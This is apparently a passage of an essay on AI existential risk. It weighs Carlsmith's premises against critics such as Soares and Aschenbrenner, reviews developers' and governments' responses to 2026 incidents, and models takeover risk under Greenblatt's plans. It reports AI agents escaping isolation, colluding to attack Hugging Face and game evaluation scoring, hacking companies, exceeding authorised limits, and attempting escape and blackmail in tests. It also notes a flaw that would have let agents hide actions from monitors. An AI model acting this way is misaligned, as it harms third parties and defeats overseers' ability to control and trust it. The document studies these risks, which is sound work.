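The most pessimistic critic is Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he writes that a dangerous system won't need to look very good at all for developers to deploy it. He expects developers to feel cornered and to convince themselves of what suits them. In one of his scenarios, a system drafts plans to kill everybody, and the developer retrains it until the plans stop appearing, despite critics' warnings that this removes only the visible symptom. In another, the employees who notice the problem have too little standing in the company to stop the project. In a third, a government already has a copy and is using it recklessly, so the developers decide that their own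 release is safer.

Soares's argument therefore doesn't require alignment to be extraordinarily difficult, only hard enough that the first team to build a sufficiently capable system can't finish the alignment work before somebody deploys one. Suppose that work takes two years. The first team fails if rivals are six months behind but succeeds if they all agree to wait three years, even though the technical problem is the same in both cases. Soares thinks failure is nearly certain even if the problem is only moderately difficult, because he has so little faith in people's ability to arrange the extra time.

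Carlsmith replies that if the head of an AI company saw a system planning to kill everybody, they would do much more than decide to retrain it. He is less sure how they would react to subtler signs. He also expects years of useful alignment work on gradually improving systems. He thinks it will take a long time before anyone gives a new system a major role, mostly because of bureaucracy and fear of new technology. Incompetence can also help. The public has reacted more strongly to small accidents with nuclear power and self-driving cars than a careful weighing of the risks might justify, and a similar overreaction to AI would slow deployment.

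### What developers did in 2026

Carlsmith and Soares made predictions about systems that didn't yet exist. By 2026, developers had systems capable enough to partly test those predictions.

The year's most serious incident began with a test of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), which in July broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own systems were responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700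 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Nobody had chosen to release these agents to attack anything, so the incident fits unintentional deployment better than deployment despite a warning. OpenAI was not the only developer to have such an incident. KTVU reports that Anthropic's systems hacked three organisations, which Anthropic discovered when it reviewed 141,000 test runs, and that Meta's model hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. These cases support Lifland's objection, and they make Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for everything outside his premises look rather small. They still fall far short of a system trying to gain lasting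 power over people.

The responses to the incidents are better evidence of whether developers heed warnings. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models in August because of concerns about security and alignment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

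Both pauses are modest evidence against the premise. A company in a close race gave up time because its systems had misbehaved. But the pauses were short, and most of the repairs Asianet Newsable describes strengthened the barriers around the agents by patching software, tightening network restrictions and improving monitoring. Controlling a system's circumstances is a legitimate way to make it safe, as the example of Bob the contractor showed, but the controls have to improve as fast as the system does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified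 this.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses. On 1 September it named the model its first to reach "Critical", the top level of its own scale for cyber risk, and two days later it began offering the model to selected customers. OpenAI went ahead despite its own most serious warning, but it restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Because the warning concerned the model's capabilities and gives little indication of whether it was misaligned, the case is weak evidence either way on whether developers will deploy misaligned systems. It counts against Carlsmith's expectation of long delays, at least for ordinary commercial use.

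The clearest case of restraint is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its planned October release after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. OpenAI thus acted on its own staff's warning about a specific system, whereas Soares had expected people in that position to be able to do little but protest.

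OpenAI's decision to hold the system back is less of a problem for Carlsmith. He always expected developers to hold back systems that visibly misbehave, partly because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on sale already, so the decision didn't leave it without a leading product. Strong evidence against Carlsmith's argument would require a developer to hold back a system that seemed to work perfectly well, on suspicion alone.

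In February, Anthropic revised its policy on dangerous capabilities and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change supports the premise that competition will lead developers to deploy misaligned systems despite warnings, although it shows what Anthropic is prepared to do rather than something it has done.

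In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic released improved versions of its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, at a standard price 20% lower than before. Ten days later, on the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised not to give in to commercial or political pressure. Exame comments that it remained unclear how the commitment would change the products. The November releases don't contradict the essay, since a company can slow down without stopping all releases, but they don't show much slowing either.

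On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in general releases. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) gives more detail and reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. If Mathur is right, Anthropic delayed building a system, which is a different decision from withholding a finished one that customers are waiting for.

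The delay still counts against the premise. According to Mathur, no incident prompted it, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If the gap were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may also extend the delay if progress by January doesn't satisfy him. Yet in the same essay, which KTVU quotes, he rejects a full stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. So his case for continuing depends partly on what he expects rivals to do and partly on a technical judgment about whether AI can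 be built safely.

### Conduct when the stakes are higher

Caution has cost developers fairly little money so far. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8% around the time of the announcement. One day's share price can move for many reasons, but investors plainly didn't punish the company for a six-week delay. They might react differently to a two-year delay. Investors already have a lot of money at stake. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, had led a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking the day before.

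In the formula, both *G* and *L* will grow as the systems become more useful. A developer that thinks its next system might kill its own staff has a reason for caution that no developer has had so far, and this could make future conduct better than today's. The balance between *G* and *L* will depend partly on *p*, which may be harder to judge for more capable systems. Redwood Research argues that today's alignment assessments aren't critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessments find. Later models may be more dangerous and better at evading detection, in which case the decision to release them will depend much more on the assessments.

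The record of 2026 also comes mostly from two American companies under close public scrutiny. If the risk depends on the least careful developer, their restraint is reassuring only until a less careful developer can build equally capable systems. Their problems could also be fixed, or at least patched, quickly. A better test would be a developer with good evidence against its most valuable system, no older model to sell in its place, a rival close behind, and a fault that takes years to repair, but no decision in 2026 combined all of these conditions.

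## Whether people will correct failures in time

When a company releases a misaligned system, people may still notice what it is doing and stop it, which Carlsmith calls correction. This would be easy if a laboratory saw its system try to open a Bitcoin wallet, because the staff could shut it down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove. Carlsmith thinks correction may well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he wouldn't count on it.

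Neel Nanda suggested in his review that Carlsmith should treat warning shots as a separate variable. This is good advice, because correction requires three things. A system has to fail visibly while people can still stop it and others like it (warning), people have to read the failure as a warning (recognition), and they have to do enough about it soon enough (response). Whether a warning comes is largely a technical matter, since it depends on what systems can do when they start to misbehave. Recognition is institutional. Response is mostly institutional too, although how much is enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

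### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a timely warning a 60% chance. If one comes, she gives people a 70% chance of recognising it, and if they do, a 30% chance of responding adequately (all the numbers here are invented). The chance of correction is then

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 12.6%.

If she comes to trust governments more and raises her estimate of the chance of an adequate response to 80%, the chance of correction rises to 33.6%. If she were instead certain that people would recognise a warning, the original figure would rise only to 18%, and if she were certain that a warning would come, it would rise to 21%.

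How much good institutions help depends on whether they get a warning to act on. If the forecaster thinks a warning has only a 10% chance of occurring, the same improvement in the response raises the chance of correction from 2.1% to 5.6%, a gain of 3.5 percentage points instead of 21. So forecasters with low and high opinions of governments may give similar estimates if they both think governments are unlikely to get a warning.

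Slow progress might also bring several warnings. If there were three, each with an independent 12.6% chance of leading to correction, the chance that at least one did so would be about 33%, which would help almost as much as the improvement in government. But the warnings wouldn't be independent, because a society that fails to act on one probably has faults that will make it fail to act on the next, though it may also learn from the mistake.

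### Whether a warning comes in time

The main reason to expect warnings is that weak systems are bad at hiding misbehavior. Carlsmith points out that they are easier to stop and worse at predicting what they will get away with, so they should misbehave where people can see it. He quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Presumably people would then stop building systems that kept failing in the same way.

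The anonymous software engineer who objected to the climate comparison also trusts warnings and feedback. This reviewer puts the chance of high-impact failures at only 10%, against Carlsmith's 65%, but the chance of disempowerment if such failures occur at 90%. The reviewer apparently expects people to correct problems early, but is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith once the damage has reached a trillion dollars.

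Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has worked at OpenAI and reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks a lot of optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and he sees many ways that suitable ones might not occur. Carlsmith describes one himself. A system that understands why power would be useful may learn at almost the same time why it shouldn't get caught seeking it. The period of clumsy, visible power-seeking could then be very short, even if AI capabilities in general rise slowly. Visible failures would become rarer as systems got better at avoiding detection, even if nobody had fixed the underlying problem, and people might wrongly conclude that it was solved.

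In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says he thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everybody. A warning on the scale of Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a system in that range. Soares expects the usefulness of thinking to jump as its quality improves. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for some task that fourteen-year-olds would finish in the same time. If AI developers spend years going from the level of a rat to the level of a monkey in some field, their next advance might take them past the whole range in a weekend. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this argument. He replied that he had been thinking of revising his disempowerment figure, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed.

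Soares's argument is about very large warnings, and a much less capable system could cause a small one. *Preparing for a warning shot* describes an older view, which it associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, that the world would go from seeming fine to losing control with no meaningful public failure in between. It argues that this view looks weaker now that AI capabilities have proved uneven. The events of 2026 support that argument, since the July break-in at Hugging Face was a public case of agents going far beyond their task, and people survived to investigate it. A forecaster who had doubted that there would be any warnings should have raised her estimate of their probability after July. The break-in is much weaker evidence about whether a trillion-dollar warning will come, which matters a great deal if only a disaster of that size would move governments.

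Whether a failure serves as a warning depends partly on institutions, because somebody has to tell the public about it. Google took about four months to disclose its model's break-ins, and until then few people outside Google could learn from them.

### Whether people read it correctly

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares AI with spaceflight. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every part of the craft. They traced the probable cause to a worn silver-plated wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. The article argues that AI developers can't trace faults this way, so they retrain the system until the bad behaviour becomes rare. People might therefore recognise that something is wrong without being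 able to say what it is. If so, recognition is partly a technical matter, because the same investigators would learn more from a failure if they understood the systems better.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a fairly weak system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that this proved how urgently the world needs AI for defence against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could say that a smarter model would have detected the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this scenario may be too cynical.

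Another of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers, an academic computer scientist, is more hopeful about such cases and thinks that human misuse of AI might provide warnings and prompt corrections. Which view is right probably depends on the remedy people choose. A rule that slowed the release of all very capable models would help against misaligned systems even if it was aimed only at terrorists, while a crash programme to build better defensive AI could make things worse.

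People can also get used to bad behaviour from AI systems. *If Anyone Builds It* says that these systems have already tried to escape and to blackmail people in laboratory tests, and that there has been little reaction. Each case was rare or contrived enough to explain away. By the time AI systems can do these things competently, people may no longer find them alarming.

One answer is to decide beforehand what would count as a convincing warning. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that a model would give one if it subverted security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. Occasional insecure code wouldn't be enough, nor would talk of escape that a user had prompted. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* goes further and argues that most of the work happens before the event. Its author was immediately alarmed to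 hear a computer talk, having spent years thinking about what particular AI capabilities would mean. The author says several other warnings failed because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening.

The Hugging Face incident is hard to classify by this standard because the agents seem mainly to have been after the evaluation's scoring method. Readers will disagree about whether this shows a flaw in the agents' objectives or a badly secured test. Judging by its repairs, OpenAI treated the incident largely as a containment failure. Fixing containment was sensible, but it would also have been the natural response if the agents' objectives were the deeper problem and nobody knew how to change them.

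### Whether the response would be good enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, expects correction to be much easier than Carlsmith does. In his 2021 review for Open Philanthropy, he describes human society as a collection of badly behaved individuals, companies and nations that keep one another in check. His example is China, a power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, which still hasn't taken over the world. He expects a misaligned AI system to face similar opposition from people and other AI systems.

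He adds that AI needs computing hardware, and that governments can stop chip shipments with a navy and destroy data centres with missiles. He also thinks people are far too cautious about new technology. During the pandemic, American authorities suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although he thinks such trials could have brought a vaccine six months sooner and given the country that ran them a huge advantage.

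Aschenbrenner makes two exceptions. Correction could fail if AI went from ordinary to overwhelming capability almost at once, known in the field as "foom". It could also fail if many systems deceived people in the same way for years, until they controlled the armed forces of every major power. He finds the second case implausible because American and Chinese military systems would have to hide the same fault and then work together against the purpose they were built for.

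Carlsmith replies that people can lose power without any single AI system taking over, just as chimpanzees have very little power even though no single human rules the world. He imagines powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might keep one another in check indefinitely while humans lost power to all of them. The systems would not need to conspire, because if nobody had worked out how to align such systems, every developer's system would be misaligned for the same reason.

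He is also less confident about controlling hardware. Training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a trained system might do great harm with a small share of the world's chips. It could rent or steal computing power, or persuade people to provide it, and officials might not be sure enough of the danger to use military force. He doesn't assume that people will reverse every smaller seizure of power either. The world might tolerate an AI system that had escaped onto the internet and was quietly making money, as it tolerates many other problems. He is somewhat reassured by the prospect that moderately capable AI systems would bargain with people and with one another instead of forming a united bloc.

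Carlsmith's reply is strongest against the idea that competition alone is enough. Competition between companies protects customers because they can take their money elsewhere, but people might have nothing comparable to offer much more capable machines. Aschenbrenner's case also depends on people having time to act, and both of his exceptions describe systems that would leave people without that time. His confidence in institutions therefore depends on beliefs about machines. Evidence of a sudden jump in capabilities should lower his estimate of the chance of successful correction, even if his opinion of governments stayed the same.

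Soares's low opinion of governments comes largely from the pandemic. In early 2021 he advised people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, to press governments on biological risks as practice for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. It has little money behind it and, in his view, little benefit. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) concludes that the effort achieved approximately nothing. He expects AI to be much harder, because enormous commercial interests will defend it and the case for catastrophe is more abstract.

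Carlsmith found the example of gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but he answered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were far smaller disasters than the pandemic yet did a lot to turn countries against nuclear power. He imagined a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the whole internet. He could picture this leading to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb one another's largest computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he said it won't happen, because the system would have to be dangerous enough to do all that and still weak enough to lose.

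This concession is larger than it looks, because Soares's pessimism about a disaster of that size no longer rests on how people would respond, but on whether machines would give them the chance. In the terms of the worked example, he could consider an adequate response fairly likely and still expect correction to fail, because he puts the probability of the warning close to zero.

The replies to his 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum offer better precedents than the pandemic. One commenter lists the response to the 11 September attacks, the repair of the Y2K bug, the tracking of dangerous asteroids, and the American programme that helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The commenter thinks governments act when harm is sudden and might reach the decision-makers personally, and when somebody has a plan ready. Another commenter, who worked on policy in Britain during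 the pandemic, found that policy was easy to influence. A third argues that the pandemic is only one example, and that a government can be bad at one problem and good at a harder one.

A defender of Soares answers that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. This answer is plausible if alignment is very hard and time is short. It is less convincing otherwise, because a response that only has to delay a few companies for a couple of years doesn't have to be unprecedented.

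The September 11 attacks are an awkward precedent for both sides. The commenter cites them because the American government reacted strongly, but a strong reaction is not necessarily an adequate one. *If Anyone Builds It* cites them because part of the reaction was to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Officials who already wanted that war used the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people already worried about superintelligence could use a small AI disaster in a similar way, but only if they were in place beforehand.

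### Responses to the incidents of 2026

In 2026 governments had real but small AI failures to respond to. The European Union had already passed its AI Act in 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can fine developers and, if necessary, require them to withdraw a model. These powers apply to any company that offers such models in the EU. By coincidence, they took effect about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

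The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models, also applies to their developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Legislators had settled the law by April, so it can't have been a response to the events of July.

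Federal action in the United States has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. In mid-September Donald Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

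Four days before the accord, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. These talks don't limit what either country's developers may build, but they could matter in an emergency. A government is more likely to shut down its own systems if it can quickly find out whether its rival is doing the same.

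| Measure | Does it bind developers? | When it takes effect | Did it predate the July incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Yes | 2 August 2026 | Yes, in a law of 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 | Yes |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | No | Announced on 25 September 2026 | No |
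| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No |

Only the older measures in the table are binding. Officials did respond to the incidents. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but its inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In October the New York City Council heard from current and recently departed AI company staff. Inquiries and hearings can lead to binding rules, but they don't by themselves change what a company must do.

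Companies reacted faster than governments. In 2022 a commenter on Soares's post had suggested that a warning might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down without any change in policy, and OpenAI's pauses came within weeks of the incidents. Another commenter was running a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. That looks much like the outcome the traders had considered unlikely, although it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the incidents and how much from the systems' growing abilities.

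### From small failures to large ones

Governments responded to the July attack on Hugging Face with a voluntary accord, which a pessimist could call a weak response to a warning. But nobody died in the attack, and most people would have considered a ban on advanced AI an overreaction. Modest measures may have been about right for the harm done. They look inadequate mainly to people who already see the attack as a sign of something much worse, and the two sides disagree in part about whether it was.

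The mild response is therefore weak evidence about what would follow a trillion-dollar disaster. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of an adequate response to such a disaster at 30%. She thinks a mild response to small incidents was 60% likely if governments are the kind that would rise to a large disaster, and 80% likely if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 24%.

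These inputs are also invented, but any forecaster who expected a mild response in both cases should change her mind only a little. A strong response in 2026 would have been more informative, because fewer people expected one.

The record is more informative about speed. OpenAI changed its training plans within weeks of the July attack. The White House took more than two months to arrange a non-binding document, and New York's law will take effect about nine months after legislators settled it. One commenter on Soares's post says that American campaigners normally allow six to ten years to win significant legislation. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, as they did when they closed borders and schools in 2020. New laws could help correct a serious AI failure if people had three years to act. Correction within three weeks would depend on existing powers and plans, and on whether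 officials were willing to shut down data centres before they were sure of the cause, a choice they did not face in the 2026 incidents.

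## How far a single estimate moves with the expected human response

A forecaster who comes to trust governments more, or AI companies less, should change her estimate of the risk. The swing is how far an estimate moves when one premise changes from one stated value to another. If her estimate hardly moves when she imagines governments and companies behaving much better or much worse, it rests mostly on her beliefs about the technology.

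Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities to reach his estimate, so changing each one by the same proportion has the same effect on the total and doesn't help to compare the premises. Halving his figure for timelines halves the total, and so does halving his figure for disempowerment or any other premise.

Adding the same number of percentage points to each premise isn't much better. One extra point on disempowerment, which Carlsmith puts at 40%, adds about 0.13 points to the total, while one extra point on catastrophe, at 95%, adds about 0.05 (own calculations). Disempowerment has the larger effect only because its starting value is lower.

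A shop's revenue is the number of customers multiplied by what the average customer spends, so halving either would halve the revenue. But if the shopkeeper knows that people spend about £10 each and has no idea whether 50 or 500 will come, nearly all her uncertainty about revenue comes from the number of customers. Likewise, how much each premise adds to the uncertainty in a risk estimate depends on the range of values that premise could plausibly take.

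### Two swings in Carlsmith's model

The values that Carlsmith's reviewers gave for his premises are a reasonable starting point for choosing those ranges. If we leave out one reviewer with extreme figures, their probabilities run from 15% to 80% for alignment difficulty and from 20% to 95% for disempowerment. The table shows how the total changes when one of these premises moves across its range and the other five stay at Carlsmith's 2021 values (own calculations).

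| Premise moved | Range | Resulting risk | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 15% to 80% | 1.9% to 10.3% | About 8 points, or 5.3 times |
| Disempowerment | 20% to 95% | 2.6% to 12.2% | About 10 points, or 4.8 times |

Both swings are roughly fivefold, so on these numbers, uncertainty about whether anything would stop a disaster in progress affects the estimate about as much as uncertainty about how hard alignment is.

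Both premises mix human and technical factors, so their similar effects don't quite show that the two matter equally. To separate them, we would need two ranges from each reviewer. The invented forecaster's figure for disempowerment, for example, ran from 15% to 70% depending on how governments reacted, and from 25% to 60% depending on the strength of the systems. In Carlsmith's model, the first range takes the total from 1.9% to 9.0% and the second from 3.2% to 7.7%. The human response could therefore move her estimate nearly fivefold, and the strength of the systems about two and a half times. The real reviewers gave one figure each, so we don't know how much of their fivefold swing comes from the human response.

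Leaving out the extreme reviewer also affects the result, but how much depends on the measure. If we include someone who puts disempowerment at 0.01%, the bottom of the range falls from 2.6% to about 0.001%. The swing then grows from about five to more than nine thousand as a ratio, but only from about 10 to 12 in percentage points. A single very confident sceptic can therefore make a premise look overwhelmingly important on a ratio scale.

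### Moving two premises together

These calculations change one belief and hold the rest fixed, but people's beliefs about different premises tend to be connected. The software engineer, for example, gives 10% for high-impact failures and 90% for disempowerment. Adopting only the first figure would lower Carlsmith's total to 0.8%, adopting only the second would raise it to 11.6%, and adopting both would give 1.8% (own calculations). Either change alone would badly misrepresent how far the engineer's view of the human response is from Carlsmith's.

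Someone with a settled opinion of institutions would probably move both figures in the same direction. Suppose an optimist gives 40% for high-impact failures and 20% for disempowerment, and a pessimist gives 85% and 70%. With Carlsmith's values for the other premises, the optimist's total is 1.6% and the pessimist's is 11.8%, about seven times as high. These inputs are invented, but they show how one opinion about institutions can change the total more than a change to either premise alone would.

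Changes in a person's technical and institutional views can also offset each other. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on how his views have changed in five years. He used to think that misalignment was a really hard problem that needed some fundamental insight. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably deal with most of it, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or appetite for. Someone whose views changed in this way might give the same risk estimate as before, but it would depend much more on what they expect companies to do.

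### Takeover risk at different levels of political will

Another way to measure the swing is to ask a forecaster to estimate the whole risk several times, assuming a different human response each time and letting all her other beliefs adjust. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, took this approach to the risk of AI takeover in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). His plans describe how hard the world might try to prevent a takeover.

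Plan A needs the most political will. Strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, during which AI advances slowly and under control. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on alignment. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and very little support from others. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort.

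Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. This difference of 68 points, or nearly elevenfold, is much larger than either swing in Carlsmith's model. Few people expect the world to jump from one of these plans to the other, however, so Plan D is a more useful starting point. The think-tank essay describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt's 2025 figure for Plan D was about 45%, so moving from there to Plan A would cut the risk by 38 points, to less than a sixth of its starting value.

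He has since become less optimistic about Plan A. A note in the same essay gives his 2026 estimates as about 19% for Plan A and still about 45% for Plan D, a difference of 26 points, or a little over twofold. It adds that the larger reduction he first estimated would need a nearly ideal version of Plan A. If the quality of the plan explains the revision, much of the 12-point rise in his Plan A estimate also reflects assumptions about human conduct, since governments can sign an agreement and then carry it out badly.

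thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, ranks Greenblatt second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. That is a good reason to take his views on capabilities seriously. It is much weaker evidence about takeover under an international agreement that nobody has ever tried.

### What a response would be worth, and whether it is likely

None of these conditional figures is an overall estimate. To get one, a forecaster multiplies the risk under each plan by the chance of that plan and adds up the results:

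P(takeover) = the sum, over all plans, of P(plan) × P(takeover | plan).

Greenblatt's 2026 figures put the risk at 19% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. If, for simplicity, these are the only possible plans and Plan A has a 10% chance (an invented number), the overall risk is 0.1 × 19% + 0.9 × 45%, or about 42%. If Plan A has a 50% chance, the overall risk is 32%. Each ten-point increase in the probability of Plan A lowers the overall risk by 2.6 points.

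So a forecaster may believe that a good response would more than halve the risk and still give almost the same estimate as if no such response were possible, because she doesn't expect it to happen. Greenblatt seems fairly close to this position, since he endorsed Plan A while saying that it "isn't likely to happen". The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), which sets out the new version of Plan A, likewise presents the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction.

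Political news can change a risk estimate by changing either the chance that governments adopt Plan A or the risk that would remain if they did. A treaty between the United States and China would make adoption more likely, though this matters little to someone who thinks Plan A would fail anyway. Evidence that inspectors could reliably catch cheating would lower the risk under Plan A, but someone who is sure that governments won't adopt the plan has little reason to change their estimate.

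### Time for technical work

The difference between Plans A and D is only partly institutional. People choose the plan, but the plans leave different amounts of time and money for technical work. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the United States and China hold AI at about the level of the most gifted humans and keep the systems in heavily guarded data centres. The systems then spend roughly ten years working on alignment.

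How much that decade reduces the risk depends on whether alignment can be solved in a decade. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Kokotajlo's view that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, and that the world won't have that time on its current course. Nate Soares, in a comment quoted by thezvi, expects people working with AI systems on the problem to settle on wrong answers. He sees some hope in Plan A, mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down completely. Soares and Kokotajlo could agree about what governments would do under Plan A and still disagree about how much it would lower the risk.

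A third question would help separate the effect of careful conduct from that of extra time. A forecaster who has given figures for Plans D and A could also estimate the risk if companies behaved as carefully as under Plan A but had no more time than under Plan D. If her answer were 30%, careful conduct would account for 15 of the 26 percentage points between the plans (from 45% to 30%), and the extra decade for the other 11 (from 30% to 19%).

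The split can depend on which change she imagines first. If companies were as careless as they are under Plan D, an extra decade might achieve very little, because they wouldn't use it for safety work. She might say that time alone would reduce the risk only to 40%, which would leave careful conduct responsible for the other 21 points. The two changes together reduce the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, so no single division of the 26 points is correct. Her (invented) answers support only a range of 15 to 21 points for conduct.

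Some evidence suggests that AI companies could manage risk much better without any new research. The think-tank essay cites SaferAI, which rates the companies on their risk management. Anthropic has the highest overall score, at 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already in use at any of its rivals would score 59%. The 24-point difference depends on what companies are willing to do, because at least one company already follows each of these practices. However, a risk management score doesn't measure the probability of takeover, and even a company that adopted all these practices would score well below 100%. The essay's writer campaigns for more political effort and says that readers should discount the argument accordingly.

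### Biological risk and its safeguards

Expert surveys on AI risk seldom vary the technology and the human response separately, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated how this chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, acquired various abilities, and how it would change under various measures to reduce the danger.

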